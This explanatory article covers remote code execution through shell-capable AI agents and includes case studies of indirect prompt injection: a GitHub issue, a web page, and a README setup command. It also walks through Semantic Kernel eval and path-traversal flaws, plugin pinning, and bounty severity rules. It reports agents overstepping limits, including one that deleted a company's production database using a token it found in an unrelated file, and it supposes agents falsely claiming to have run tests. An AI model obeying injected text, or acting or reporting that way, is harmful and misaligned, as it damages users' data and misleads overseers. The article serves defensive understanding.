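# Remote code execution through AI agents that run system commands, and why a manipulated agent is rated a high-severity breach

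## Agents, shells and remote code execution

Remote code execution (RCE) is an attacker's ability to run code of their choice on a remote machine. It is among the most serious outcomes in computer security because the attacker can usually read and change files on that machine and use it to attack other machines. For decades, attackers generally needed a programming error to achieve RCE. AI agents that run system commands provide another route. They run commands by design, and a language model chooses the commands based on text it has read. An attacker who can get text into the model's input may therefore be able to choose the command.

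Security specialists disagree about how to rate the severity of a manipulated agent. Some rate it like any other case of remote code execution. Others argue that nobody broke in, because the user allowed the agent to run commands. Still others think the existing scores fit agents badly and want new ones.

Many programmers now use these agents every day. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), which summarizes answers from more than 30,000 people, reports that 66% of respondents who use AI work in coding agents. JetBrains (2026), which sells programming tools, found a higher rate among professional developers. Between May and July, 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent, grew more than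 fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest outside its original audience of software developers. Many of these new users have probably never typed a system command, so they are poor judges of whether one is safe.

### The agent loop

An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. A tool is a function the agent can call, for example to read a file, fetch a web page or run a command. The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, which developers call the harness, runs the tools and passes the results back to the model.

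Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the cycle works in OpenAI's Codex. The harness first assembles a text, called the prompt, and sends it to the model. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model, which can then use the result and request another call.

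Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, uses a harmless example in which a developer types "fix the failing tests". Suppose the project is a web shop. The model requests a command that runs the tests, and the harness runs it. The output shows that one test failed because a function that adds up a shopping basket failed to apply a discount. With that error message now in its prompt, the model requests a search for the function's name. It then asks to read the file that the search found, requests an edit that applies the discount, and requests the tests again. This time they pass, and the model tells the developer briefly what it changed.

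The developer typed four words, without naming a file or a command. After the first step, each choice depended on text that a tool had returned. Agents are appealing because they can work this way, which is also why nobody watches every step. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail, defines an agent as a system that takes a high-level goal, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts through tools and revises its plan, while humans check on it far less often than it acts. Bolin points out that a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

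Codex begins each new request to the model with the conversation so far. This matters for security because a paragraph that the agent read at its third step is still in the prompt at its thirtieth, unless the harness has since replaced the history with a shorter version to save space.

### The shell and the rights it carries

A shell is a program that lets a user or another program give commands to an operating system. Codex has a tool for running shell commands. The model supplies a command, a working folder and a time limit, and gets back the command's output.

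Developers could instead write a separate tool for every job, such as running tests, installing a library or recording a change in the project's history. A shell gives the agent access to every program already on the machine. As Anthropic puts it, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." But a shell isn't limited to one purpose. An attacker who gained control of the weather tool, one of the sample tools in Bolin's account, could only fetch forecasts, while one who controlled the shell tool could do anything the machine's other programs can do together.

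Control over an agent's commands is valuable to an attacker because operating systems assign rights to accounts, and a program ordinarily runs with the rights of the account that started it. This applies to the agent and to each command it launches. The operating system treats a command that the model requested the same way as one that the developer typed. The command can therefore usually open the developer's documents and source code, read keys and passwords that other programs have saved, and connect to whatever the machine can reach, including servers on a company's internal network that outsiders cannot reach.

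In the mode where it asks before acting, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, asks the user before its file tools touch anything outside the project folder. But Anthropic warns that a shell command, once approved, can still write anywhere the user's account can. On Linux, Claude Code keeps its own access keys in a file whose settings let only the owner's account read or change it. This keeps out other people who use the same computer, but it doesn't stop the agent's commands, because they run under the owner's account.

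An agent's access has limits. A command run from an account without administrator rights doesn't have those rights either. Some agents run in the cloud instead of on the user's computer. Anthropic, for example, offers cloud sessions that each run in a separate virtual machine, with the user's main credentials for GitHub, a site where developers keep and share code, stored outside it. On any machine, a developer can also run the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach, although sandboxes have their own weaknesses.

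An agent's settings determine whether a person sees a command before it runs. In Claude Code's Manual mode, most commands require the user's approval, except for a built-in set of read-only commands. In Auto mode, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe.

### What remote code execution means

Arbitrary code execution is an attacker's ability to run any code they like on a target machine or inside a target program. It is called remote code execution when the attacker can do this from elsewhere, typically over a network. An attacker who can run arbitrary code can decide what to do after exploiting the flaw, and can change their mind later, whereas a flaw that only lets them delete one file or reveal one record limits them to that effect.

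An attacker's code normally gets the rights of the program it came in through. A flaw in a web browser, for instance, lets an attacker act as the person using the browser, but the attacker needs another flaw to become an administrator. The same rule applies to an agent's commands.

Attackers have traditionally relied on programming errors. Many of these are memory errors, and the classic example is the buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an input, then copies in a longer one without checking its length. The excess overwrites adjacent memory, which can include the address of the instruction the processor will run next. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully can make the processor run their own code.

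Command injection is possible when a program builds a shell command using text supplied by a user. The attacker needs no such knowledge of memory. For example, a website might insert the name of an uploaded picture into the command that shrinks the picture. If the name contains characters that the shell treats as a separator between commands, the shell also runs whatever command the visitor wrote after them.

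An attack can enter through something as harmless-looking as a log message. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software. When Log4j logged a message containing certain text, it could fetch code from an address in that text and run it. An attacker therefore only had to get a server to log such a message to run code on it.

A reported flaw like this normally receives a CVE, a public identifier for one known vulnerability in one product. Analysts rate its severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is based on a fixed set of questions about how an attack proceeds and what it damages.

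### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It differs from jailbreaking, in which someone gets a model to break its own safety rules, because the attacker may want the model to do something ordinary, such as run a command.

In a direct injection, the attacker types the injected text into the system. This matters when the machine belongs to somebody else. For example, if a company connects the chat window on its website to an agent with a shell, a visitor who persuades the agent to run a command has run it on the company's server. Developers gain nothing by doing this on their own laptops, where they can already run commands themselves.

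An indirect injection sits in content that the agent reads as it works. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses a system to score job applications, and a candidate hides an instruction in a CV to disregard the system's existing instructions and approve the application. The candidate has no access to the system, but when the recruiter feeds in the CV, the model treats the hidden text as an order.

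For an agent with a shell, indirect prompt injection is the kind that most resembles RCE, because the attacker is remote and never logs in, and the victim is the agent's owner. Attackers have many opportunities, since most of what an agent does is read other people's text. Syed and colleagues mention web pages, emails and database records. A coding agent also reads strangers' source files and the output of strangers' programs.

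### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

In buffer overflows, command injection and the hidden line in the CV, a system treats input as an instruction when it should have handled it as data. In the article, David C argues against assuming that programmers will fix the CV problem the way they fixed the other two.

SQL injection is a relative of command injection that targets databases. It was a problem for websites for years but is now rare because programmers adopted parameterised queries, which send the database the instruction and the user's input separately. The database engine handles the input only as data, so it never executes what the user types. Processor designers have taken a similar approach to memory errors, with chips that can tag a region of memory by its purpose and enforce the tag.

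A language model receives a single sequence of tokens (word fragments) and computes which token is likely to come next. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's file all go through the same calculation. A prompt therefore contains no security boundary, meaning a line that a system is designed to guarantee attackers cannot cross without permission.

Codex labels each item in the initial prompt with a role, and the roles have an order of priority, with the system's instructions at the top and the user's below them. This helps, but Bolin describes a role as indicating how much weight the model should give an item. The model learns to apply that weighting in training, and what it has learned can fail on an input that nobody anticipated. David C makes the same criticism of other common defences, such as training a model to prefer real instructions over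 text that resembles them, marking untrusted passages, or scanning for attacks. The underlying technology does not separate instructions from other text, so these defences lower the chance of a successful attack without ruling one out.

A further difficulty, which better labels would not remove, is that an agent has to act on what it reads. In the web-shop example, the error message was data by any definition, and the agent was right to base its next step on it. If the message had included advice to install a missing library, following that advice might well have been right too. Some project files are even written to instruct the agent. Claude Code loads one called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and can use a similar file written for other agents in its place. A rule against taking direction from files would therefore stop the agent doing its job. The model has to judge whether the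 user would want a given instruction followed, which can't be determined from a label on the text.

How bad this is in practice depends on how often models judge wrongly. David C bases his argument on how models work and gives no error rate. He says there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection in the way that programmers fixed SQL injection. Claude Code usually has a separate model call read a web page and pass only its answer to the agent, so the agent does not see the raw page. Anthropic still tells users that no system is completely immune to attack.

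David C prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged user tricks into using its privileges for them. Software engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is inherently confusable. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed and consider the impact, which he equates with the worst that could follow from giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. If one of those tools is a shell, the attacker could run commands of their choice on someone else's machine, which is remote code execution.

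## How an attacker's text becomes a running command

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, NVIDIA researchers showed how a stranger could take over a programmer's computer by filing a bug report. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes how the researchers put a fake Python library called PyCronos on GitHub. From a separate account, they filed an issue (a public report attached to a project) claiming that the library was broken on Windows and giving a command to reproduce the error. The command actually downloaded and ran the researchers' own program.

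The researchers tried this on a demonstration release of Anthropic's Computer Use agent, which works from screenshots. When a user asked for help with the project's open issues, the agent opened the report, read the command on the screen and ran it. The researchers' program then connected back to them, and they could run whatever they liked on the machine. Anthropic had released the agent with a warning about prompt injection and advice to use it only in an isolated environment.

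### The chain, link by link

The attack took five steps: the researchers placed the text, the agent read it, the model requested a command, the harness passed the command on, and the operating system ran it. A defence at any of these steps would have stopped the attack.

The attacker needed only a GitHub account to place the text. The project was working as intended, because open projects want reports from strangers. The weakness is that nobody controls who writes the material an agent works from. An agent that read only its owner's files would be much harder for an attacker to reach, but it would also be useless for most of the jobs people give it.

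The agent then has to read the text. Often the user sends it there, as in the PyCronos case, and sometimes the developer does too. In the standing instructions for Cursor, a popular coding agent, the developer told the model that issues and pull requests (proposed changes to a project) contain useful information, and that it should fetch the full text of any that looked relevant. Agents can also reach the text without being sent to it. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, remarks in Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* that many agents "really like following and clicking on links", so an attacker may only need a link to a page they control. The security failure at this step is that the harness puts a stranger's words into the same prompt as the user's request.

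Next, the model has to request the wrong thing. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), injected text can change which tool the model selects, which arguments it supplies, or how it interprets the results of earlier calls. The model's most obvious mistake is to treat an attacker's text as an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious one, in which the model wrongly treats the text as trustworthy data and is mistaken, for example, about who wrote a comment. The agent still does what its user asked, but with false information, so a monitor that compares its actions with the user's request detects nothing unusual. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and attributed every attack on agents' tools to a single cause, essentially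 trusting the wrong party.

Models don't always make this mistake. When NVIDIA's researchers gave Cursor the same PyCronos issue, it detected that the command would download and run code from elsewhere, warned the user and refused to run it.

If the model makes the request, the harness can check the arguments, refuse the call or ask the user. The attack continues only if the check is missing or too narrow, or if the user says yes. Choi and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all ask by default before they run a shell command. But the model writes the explanation the user sees, so a model that has misread its data will offer a convincing reason for a harmful command. Approval can also fail without any mistake by the user. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* reports that in October 2025 the security firm's auditors got commands to run without approval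 in three popular agent products, which they did not name.

In the last step, the operating system correctly runs the command with the agent's rights. Any failure at this step comes from somebody's earlier decision to run the agent from an account with far more access than the task needed.

The attack needs an error only in the model's judgement or in the software that handles its request. Every other step is normal operation. Microsoft's security researchers, who have published two attacks of this kind on the company's own software, conclude from this that a language model "is not a security boundary" and that developers should treat any argument a model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

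### History since 2023

In November 2023 *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* warned, citing work by Greshake and colleagues from the same year, that indirect prompt injection let outsiders carry out seemingly arbitrary actions merely by hosting data that an agent read. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) notes that two later studies, LLMSmith and AgentFuzz, showed that text generated by a model could trigger ordinary code flaws in agent frameworks and applications. In August 2025 Rehberger published daily accounts of exploits against agents. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, included "Unexpected Code Execution" in its first list for agents, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises. Old designs are still vulnerable. In tests reported in *An Exploration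 of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), a simple query got past a prompt-injection filter and led PALChain, an early component that has a model write a program and then runs it, to produce code that read sensitive files.

### Persuading an agent that has a shell

The shortest route is through a general shell tool. The tool exists to run commands, so the harness has little to check, and whether the attacker's command runs depends almost entirely on whether the model requests it.

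A web page can be enough to make an agent run an attacker's program, as Rehberger showed with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. He asked the agent only to load a website. The page contained instructions to download and run a program, and the agent followed them. The program then connected to a server that Rehberger controlled, from which he could operate the machine. He had written the page months earlier for an attack on Anthropic's Computer Use agent, and changed only the program it delivered. The page worked on both companies' agents because it didn't rely on a programming error in either, whereas an exploit for a memory error usually works on one product, and often on only some of its versions.

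Rehberger reported the problem to the project privately on 13 March 2025. The developers acknowledged it at the end of that month but answered none of his later questions, and he made it public on 10 August. The developers had already advised users to run the local version in a sandbox. Rehberger points out that a sandbox confines the damage but leaves any code, data or passwords inside it exposed.

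After Cursor refused the command in the issue, NVIDIA's researchers put their code in a software package that looked harmless. They then opened a pull request that added the package to PyCronos's list of required packages. When a user asked Cursor to review the open pull requests, it fetched the proposed change and installed the listed packages to test it. Python packages can run code during installation, and this one gave the researchers control of the machine again.

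Cursor's auto-run feature was on, so nobody had to approve the installation. A person probably would not have objected anyway, because developers install a project's packages with the same command many times a week. Cursor's guardrail had earlier caught a dangerous instruction in the text of an issue. This time there was no such instruction to catch, because the harmful part was in a file that the agent had no particular reason to read.

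Both of those attacks date from 2025, and models have improved since, but similar attacks still worked in 2026. In July, Choi and colleagues reported using comments on GitHub issues to achieve remote code execution on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged their reports. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how text in a library's source code got Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's commands while checking that library for security problems. The test included Claude models up to Opus 4.8, and Codex used GPT-5.5. Both agents were in their standard automatic modes, which can run commands without the user approving each one.

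NVIDIA, much like David C, advises developers to "assume prompt injection" and design the rest of the system accordingly. This advice also applies to agents without a shell.

### A city name that Python ran as code

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. A framework supplies ready-made parts, so one flawed part can affect many applications whose developers never examined that part. Microsoft's researchers found such a flaw, CVE-2026-26030, and built a small hotel-search agent to demonstrate it.

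The agent gives the model a hotel search tool that takes a city name. If a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the tool with the argument "Paris". The tool first discards hotels in other cities, then ranks the rest by how closely they match the request in meaning. It has no shell and does not appear able to start a program.

The trouble was in how it discarded hotels. It could have compared each hotel's city with the word it received. Semantic Kernel instead wrote a tiny Python program as a piece of text, pasted the city into it between two quotation marks, and gave the result to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. For Paris, the program looked like this:

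`lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`

A lambda is a short function without a name. This one takes a hotel as x and returns "true" if the hotel's city is Paris.

Semantic Kernel did not clean up the value the model supplied before pasting it in. Quotation marks mark where the name begins and ends, so a "city" that contains a quotation mark ends the name early, and Python treats whatever follows as part of the program. The website that pasted a picture's name into a shell command made the same mistake, but here the attacker works through a model, writing text that leads it to call the hotel search with an argument the attacker chose. If the agent answers the public, the attacker can do this with a direct injection.

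The framework's developers had anticipated the danger and added a validator to check code before it reached `eval`. The validator parsed the code into a syntax tree, which represents the code's structure, and rejected anything other than a lambda so that nobody could submit a whole script. It also searched the tree for forbidden names, such as those of functions that open files or run other code. In case something slipped through, the developers removed Python's built-in functions from the environment where the code ran.

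Microsoft's researchers defeated each of these measures. The validator tested only the outer form of the code, so they put theirs inside a valid lambda. The blocklist lacked several of the names they used. It also covered only two of the ways Python code can refer to something, so a forbidden name written in another way would have passed, though the researchers didn't need this gap. Removing the built-in functions made no difference, because every value in Python is linked to its type, and types are linked to one another. Code can follow these links to the machinery for loading modules, and then load one that can run system commands. On the test machine the attack opened the Windows calculator, the traditional harmless proof that an attacker can start any program.

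A blocklist works only if its author anticipates every dangerous expression. A language as flexible as Python has too many ways to write the same thing, and an attacker needs only one that the author missed.

The fix has four parts, and it mostly replaces the list of forbidden things with lists of permitted ones:

- The validator accepts a filter only if every element of its syntax tree is of a permitted kind, such as a comparison, a logical operator, arithmetic or a fixed value.
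- If the filter calls a function, that function must be on a list of safe ones.
- A blocklist remains, and it covers the attributes that lead from a value to its type and onwards.
- The only name that may stand by itself is the lambda's own parameter, x in the example, so a filter can't mention system modules at all.

These rules don't affect selecting hotels by city, which needs only a comparison. However, the filter is still a lambda, so it is safe only if the permitted lists contain nothing dangerous. A tool that compared the city directly would need no lists, just as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection without them.

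CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) lists the flaw with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. The flaw affected only Semantic Kernel agents that used the Python version before 1.39.4 and ran their search on the framework's in-memory store with the default settings. The attacker also needed some way to influence what the agent read. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), the official record, suggests that anyone unable to upgrade should avoid the in-memory store in live systems.

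Microsoft's researchers say the model was not at fault, because it did its job of turning language into a tool call. That seems right for this flaw, since a properly written hotel search would have treated the strange argument as a city name, found no hotels and returned an empty list, no matter how thoroughly the attacker had fooled the model. A shell tool can't be repaired in a similar way, because a shell is supposed to run the command it receives.

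### Similar flaws in other tools

The hotel search is one case from one framework. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same type of flaw in 39,884 open-source projects that provide tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Programs that provide these tools are called MCP servers. The standard sets the format of a tool call, but it doesn't check whether an argument makes sense or limit what the tool may do with it.

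Their system first traced each server's source code to determine whether an argument could reach a dangerous operation, such as a shell command, without passing a suitable check. It then wrote requests to a real agent connected to the server, monitored what the agent sent, and reworded the requests until the attack had a visible effect or the system stopped its attempts. It confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, which had led to 67 CVEs by the time of publication.

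That is about one flaw for every 376 projects. The true number is probably higher, because the system could detect only three kinds of flaw. But some of the 106 only expose files or make the server send requests to addresses that outsiders shouldn't reach, and would not let an attacker run commands.

A flaw in bytebot, a popular open-source agent that operates a desktop inside a container (a type of sandbox), allowed attackers to run commands. Its tool for writing a file inserted the file's location into a shell command that ran with administrator rights, so an attacker who could influence the location could take full control of the container. The tool's description didn't indicate this risk. Cisco's scanner, which judges tools largely by their descriptions, missed 95 of 130 servers with known flaws, whereas Sun and colleagues' system missed 10. The comparison favors Sun and colleagues' system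 because it had originally found 67 of those flaws, but a plausible reason for Cisco's misses is that a description can't show what the code does with an argument.

The agents in these tests hindered some attacks, apparently by accident, because models tend to tidy the arguments they pass to tools. When a tool expected a project number and the request contained something else, the agent put a number back in. In another case, the agent kept neutralising the quotation marks and semicolons that the attack depended on, and the automated attack system needed as many as seven rounds to get its argument through intact. An attacker with such a system can keep trying.

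Sun and colleagues left out of their count any tool that exists to run commands. They don't regard such a tool as vulnerable, because an agent that uses it to run a command is doing what its developers expected. By that rule, bytebot's file tool has a vulnerability but an ordinary shell tool doesn't, even though an attacker who gets control of either can run commands on the machine behind it.

### A file that the system runs later

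An attacker can also have the agent save a file in a place where the operating system will run it later. Microsoft's researchers found this flaw (CVE-2026-25592) in the .NET version of Semantic Kernel.

The framework includes a plugin that lets an agent run Python code in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. The sandbox has its own file system so that code inside it can't touch the machine that hosts the agent. Developers still need to move files in and out, so the plugin includes helper functions that run on the host.

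Someone had accidentally marked the download function with a label that makes Semantic Kernel offer it to the model as a tool. The model could then use one of the function's arguments to choose where on the host to save the file, and no code checked that location.

The attack combines two tool calls. Injected text first leads the agent to write a script inside the sandbox, where it cannot harm the host. The text then leads the agent to download the script into the host's Startup folder. When the user next signs in, Windows automatically runs the folder's contents, including the script, outside the sandbox and with the user's rights.

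Neither call runs a command on the host. Someone monitoring for suspicious commands would have seen the agent use its sandbox as intended and then transfer a file. The script might not run until the next day, long after the session that produced it ended. The upload function had a similar flaw in both the Python and .NET versions. It accepted any location on the host, so injected text could have made the agent copy keys and passwords into the sandbox.

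Microsoft fixed the download flaw by removing the label that exposed the function to the model. The model can no longer call the function, which by itself breaks the attack. Developers can still call it from their own code, but the framework now works out the destination's full path and checks that it lies in a permitted folder. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) gives 1.71.0 as the first safe version. In the same record, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation as of 9 February 2026.

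INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government database, also scores the flaw 9.9 and classes it as path traversal, an old category for programs that let outsiders choose a file location they shouldn't be able to reach. The Startup folder is only one such location. Coding agents spend much of their time writing tests, build scripts and settings files, which other programs may later run or apply, so for these agents permission to write files can amount to permission to run commands.

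### Plugin4Shell, where no model was deceived

All the attacks so far required a model to request something its user would not have wanted or to misread its input. On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a flaw that gave attackers remote code execution through coding agents without either.

The flaw concerned plugins, the add-ons that users install to give an agent new abilities. They are a tempting target because, as Red Hat (2026) warns, plugins for Claude Code run outside any sandbox with all of the user's permissions. Red Hat also warns that a user who reinstalls a plugin without a fixed version gets whatever code is newest. Marketplaces, the catalogues from which agents install plugins, address the version problem by pinning. A reviewer checks one snapshot of the plugin's code, and the marketplace records that snapshot's 40-character identifier. Every agent should then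 install exactly the code the reviewer checked.

According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, four agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the pinned snapshot of a plugin but never confirmed that they had received it. Whoever controlled the place where the plugin's code was stored could make the request return different code. The agent would install that code while its records still showed the pinned version.

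This failure was in the installer, which is conventional software, and the model had no part in it. It would have happened even if the model had been completely immune to prompt injection. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix, which is also conventional, as a single line that compares the code on the disk with the pin and stops if they differ. That comparison gives the right answer every time, whereas the known defences against prompt injection only make an attack less likely to succeed.

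AIR calls the attack zero-click because agents can install the substituted code automatically, so the victim has to do nothing beyond normal use. That is accurate, but the victim must already have the plugin, and the attacker must control its source, whether as a dishonest author, through a maintainer's stolen account or by taking over a project that changed hands. A PyCronos-style attack needs only an issue on a public project. AIR sells a plugin marketplace, which it says was not affected, so it gains from alarm about other marketplaces. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their products in response, which is good evidence that the flaw was real.

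Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages on 27 September. Anthropic had released its fix in June, in a version whose release notes don't mention it, and OpenAI's changelog listed a fix for Codex. Google had told AIR that it would not fix Gemini CLI, which it is retiring for most users. Digital Matters found no sign of a fix for Copilot, no CVE for the flaw, and no advisory from any of the four companies.

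## How a hijacked agent differs from a hallucination or a mistake

Suppose a developer is thinking of using an open-source library and asks a coding agent to summarise the project. The agent can read files and has a shell. The request could go wrong in at least four ways:

- The agent writes that the library works on Windows, when it works only on Linux.
- It writes that it ran the project's tests and that they all passed, but it never ran them.
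- It does run the tests, tries to clear up the temporary files they leave behind, and deletes a folder containing a week of the developer's own work.
- The project's README, the file that introduces it to newcomers, includes a line telling AI agents to run a setup command first. The agent runs the command, which installs an attacker's program.

The first two cases are hallucinations, the third is a mistake, and in the fourth an attacker has hijacked the agent. Only the fourth is remote code execution, because it is the only one in which an outsider chooses what runs.

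| Outcome | Did a command run? | Who chose it? | Can an attacker repeat it? | What would show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | No | Nobody | No, if the model simply erred | The project's files contradict the summary |
| Claim to have run the tests | No | Nobody | No, if the model simply erred | The harness has no record of the tests |
| Deleted folder | Yes | The model | No, because nobody outside controls the error | A process record and missing files, with no text that asked for the deletion |
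| Attacker's program | Yes | The attacker | Yes, against other agents that read the README and obey it | A process record, new files, a network connection, and the line in the README |

An attacker can also cause the first two outcomes. If the README falsely claims Windows support, the summary will probably repeat the claim, and hidden instructions could make the agent report tests it never ran. The attacker may benefit from misleading the developer, but none of the attacker's code has run.

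An agent's mistake can also become an attack. If someone finds wording that makes agents delete the wrong folder and puts it in a public project, that person is choosing the action, even though the agent runs the same command it would run by mistake. An investigator therefore can't tell a mistake from an attack from the command alone.

### Evidence that code ran, and of who chose it

The harness's log is better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own account, because the harness carries out the tool calls. The agent's account is more model output, and a model that invented a test run can also invent an explanation. If a complete log contains no call that ran the tests, the agent didn't run them.

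The operating system's own records matter most for commands that did run. Microsoft advises Semantic Kernel users to check the machine that hosts the agent for suspicious programs that the agent's process started, outbound network connections, and changes that would let an attacker's code run again later. The search should cover the whole time a vulnerable version was installed, since upgrading doesn't rule out an earlier break-in. Anyone who finds such traces should treat the machine as compromised and replace the passwords and keys that the agent could reach.

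Microsoft also published ready-made Windows searches that find cases where a Semantic Kernel process started a command shell, a download tool or a program that reports which user is signed in. These searches work well for agents like the hotel-search agent, which has no reason to start any of these programs. A coding agent routinely starts shells, so the same searches would mostly return its ordinary work.

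To tell an attack from a mistake by a coding agent, an investigator has to compare each command with the user's request and everything the agent had read by then. The commands alone aren't enough, because the deleted folder and the attacker's program both appear in the record as genuine commands that the agent ran with the developer's rights. The text that led to a command may be gone if the harness kept only a shortened history or the attacker has since edited the page it was on, so some real attacks will look like mistakes.

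### How Microsoft draws the line

Microsoft pays outside researchers for reports of security flaws, so it has had to specify in writing which AI failures qualify. Under the terms of its *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, Microsoft typically pays nothing for a report of a hallucination in which the model "pretends to run arbitrary code provided to it".

A chatbot that pretends to run a command can fool a careful researcher. Asked to list the files on its server, it can reply with plausible file names without running anything, because its training text contains many real file lists. The researcher then believes they have broken into the server, when the model made the list up. A model can't fake an effect outside the conversation, such as a calculator opening on the test machine or a connection arriving at a server the researcher controls.

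Microsoft's terms from late 2024 already had this exclusion, and also excluded cases where a model "supposedly" leaked its standing instructions. The current terms exclude attempts to leak those instructions whether or not the leak is real. Microsoft applied the same rule on pretended code to Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, in a contest for invited researchers in February and March 2026.

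A bug report can earn a researcher a lot if the code really runs. Microsoft offers up to $30,000 for code injection in Copilot, but only up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection. It pays nothing for an injection that has no security impact on anyone except the attacker. In late 2024 inference manipulation could itself earn $30,000, but under the present terms researchers can earn more by showing what an injection led to.

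Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems makes a similar division. An injection that lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, is rated Critical or Important depending on whether the victim has to do anything. An injection that only influences the model's output has a separate entry. The setup command in the README counts as a privileged action, since the agent runs it with the developer's rights. If the README only tricked the agent into praising the library, it would count as influenced output.

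Microsoft handles harmful content separately and gives it no severity rating. Its content category for false information covers material created to deceive, so an unintentional error about Windows support would probably not qualify. The deleted folder has no obvious place in either scheme, because Microsoft wrote the severity ratings for attacks and the content categories for model output.

Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, describes a similar distinction at Intigriti, a company that runs bounty programmes for others. If an injection makes a shop's chatbot reveal another customer's order, Intigriti treats it as a security flaw. Hateful language from the chatbot gives nobody access to anything, and its harm depends on the audience. Barlow also accounts for an agent's own errors by listing unsafe tool use alongside harmful and misleading output.

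### Destroying data without an attacker

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that two credentials didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

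To do that it needed a token, a string that authorises requests to Railway, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token for managing web addresses, without realising that it could also be used to delete live data. The agent sent a single request, and nine seconds later the database and the backups stored on the same volume were gone.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms piece together newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

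Railway's account agrees on the main facts. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the request carried valid authorisation and that Railway's system honoured it as it would any other. But Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, though the steps for creating one didn't make it clear which to choose. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full.

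When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This explanation, which Crane presents as a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to an accusing question. The evidence for the deletion itself is much stronger, because the customer and the host both published the request.

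An attacker who hijacked the agent could have sent the same request and caused the rental firms the same disruption that Saturday. The incident still wasn't a breach in security terms, because nobody outside the company gained access to anything or learned anything. European data-protection law defines a breach more broadly and includes the accidental destruction of personal data. The harm was also limited to what the agent happened to do. An attacker could have copied the customer records before deleting them, demanded money for their return, or kept the token and come back later. They could also have used the same text to try to hijack other companies' agents.

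The accident showed how much damage anyone in control of that agent could do, but not how easily an outsider could take control. Railway has since changed its programming interface so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours, as they already did in its dashboard, and customers can cancel them in the meantime. The delay helps protect data from deletion by a confused or malicious agent, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from reading the data.

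Sometimes the user has approved the step that does the damage. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes how Claude Code destroyed the system behind his online courses in February 2026, including two and a half years of students' work. He had asked it to remove duplicate resources it had created by accident. The agent loaded an old file that listed the real system, then said it would run a command that destroys everything on the list. Grigorev thought this sounded reasonable and let it run. Amazon, his hosting provider, restored the database a day later. He blames himself for relying on the agent too much, and notes that it had earlier advised him to keep the two projects involved separate.

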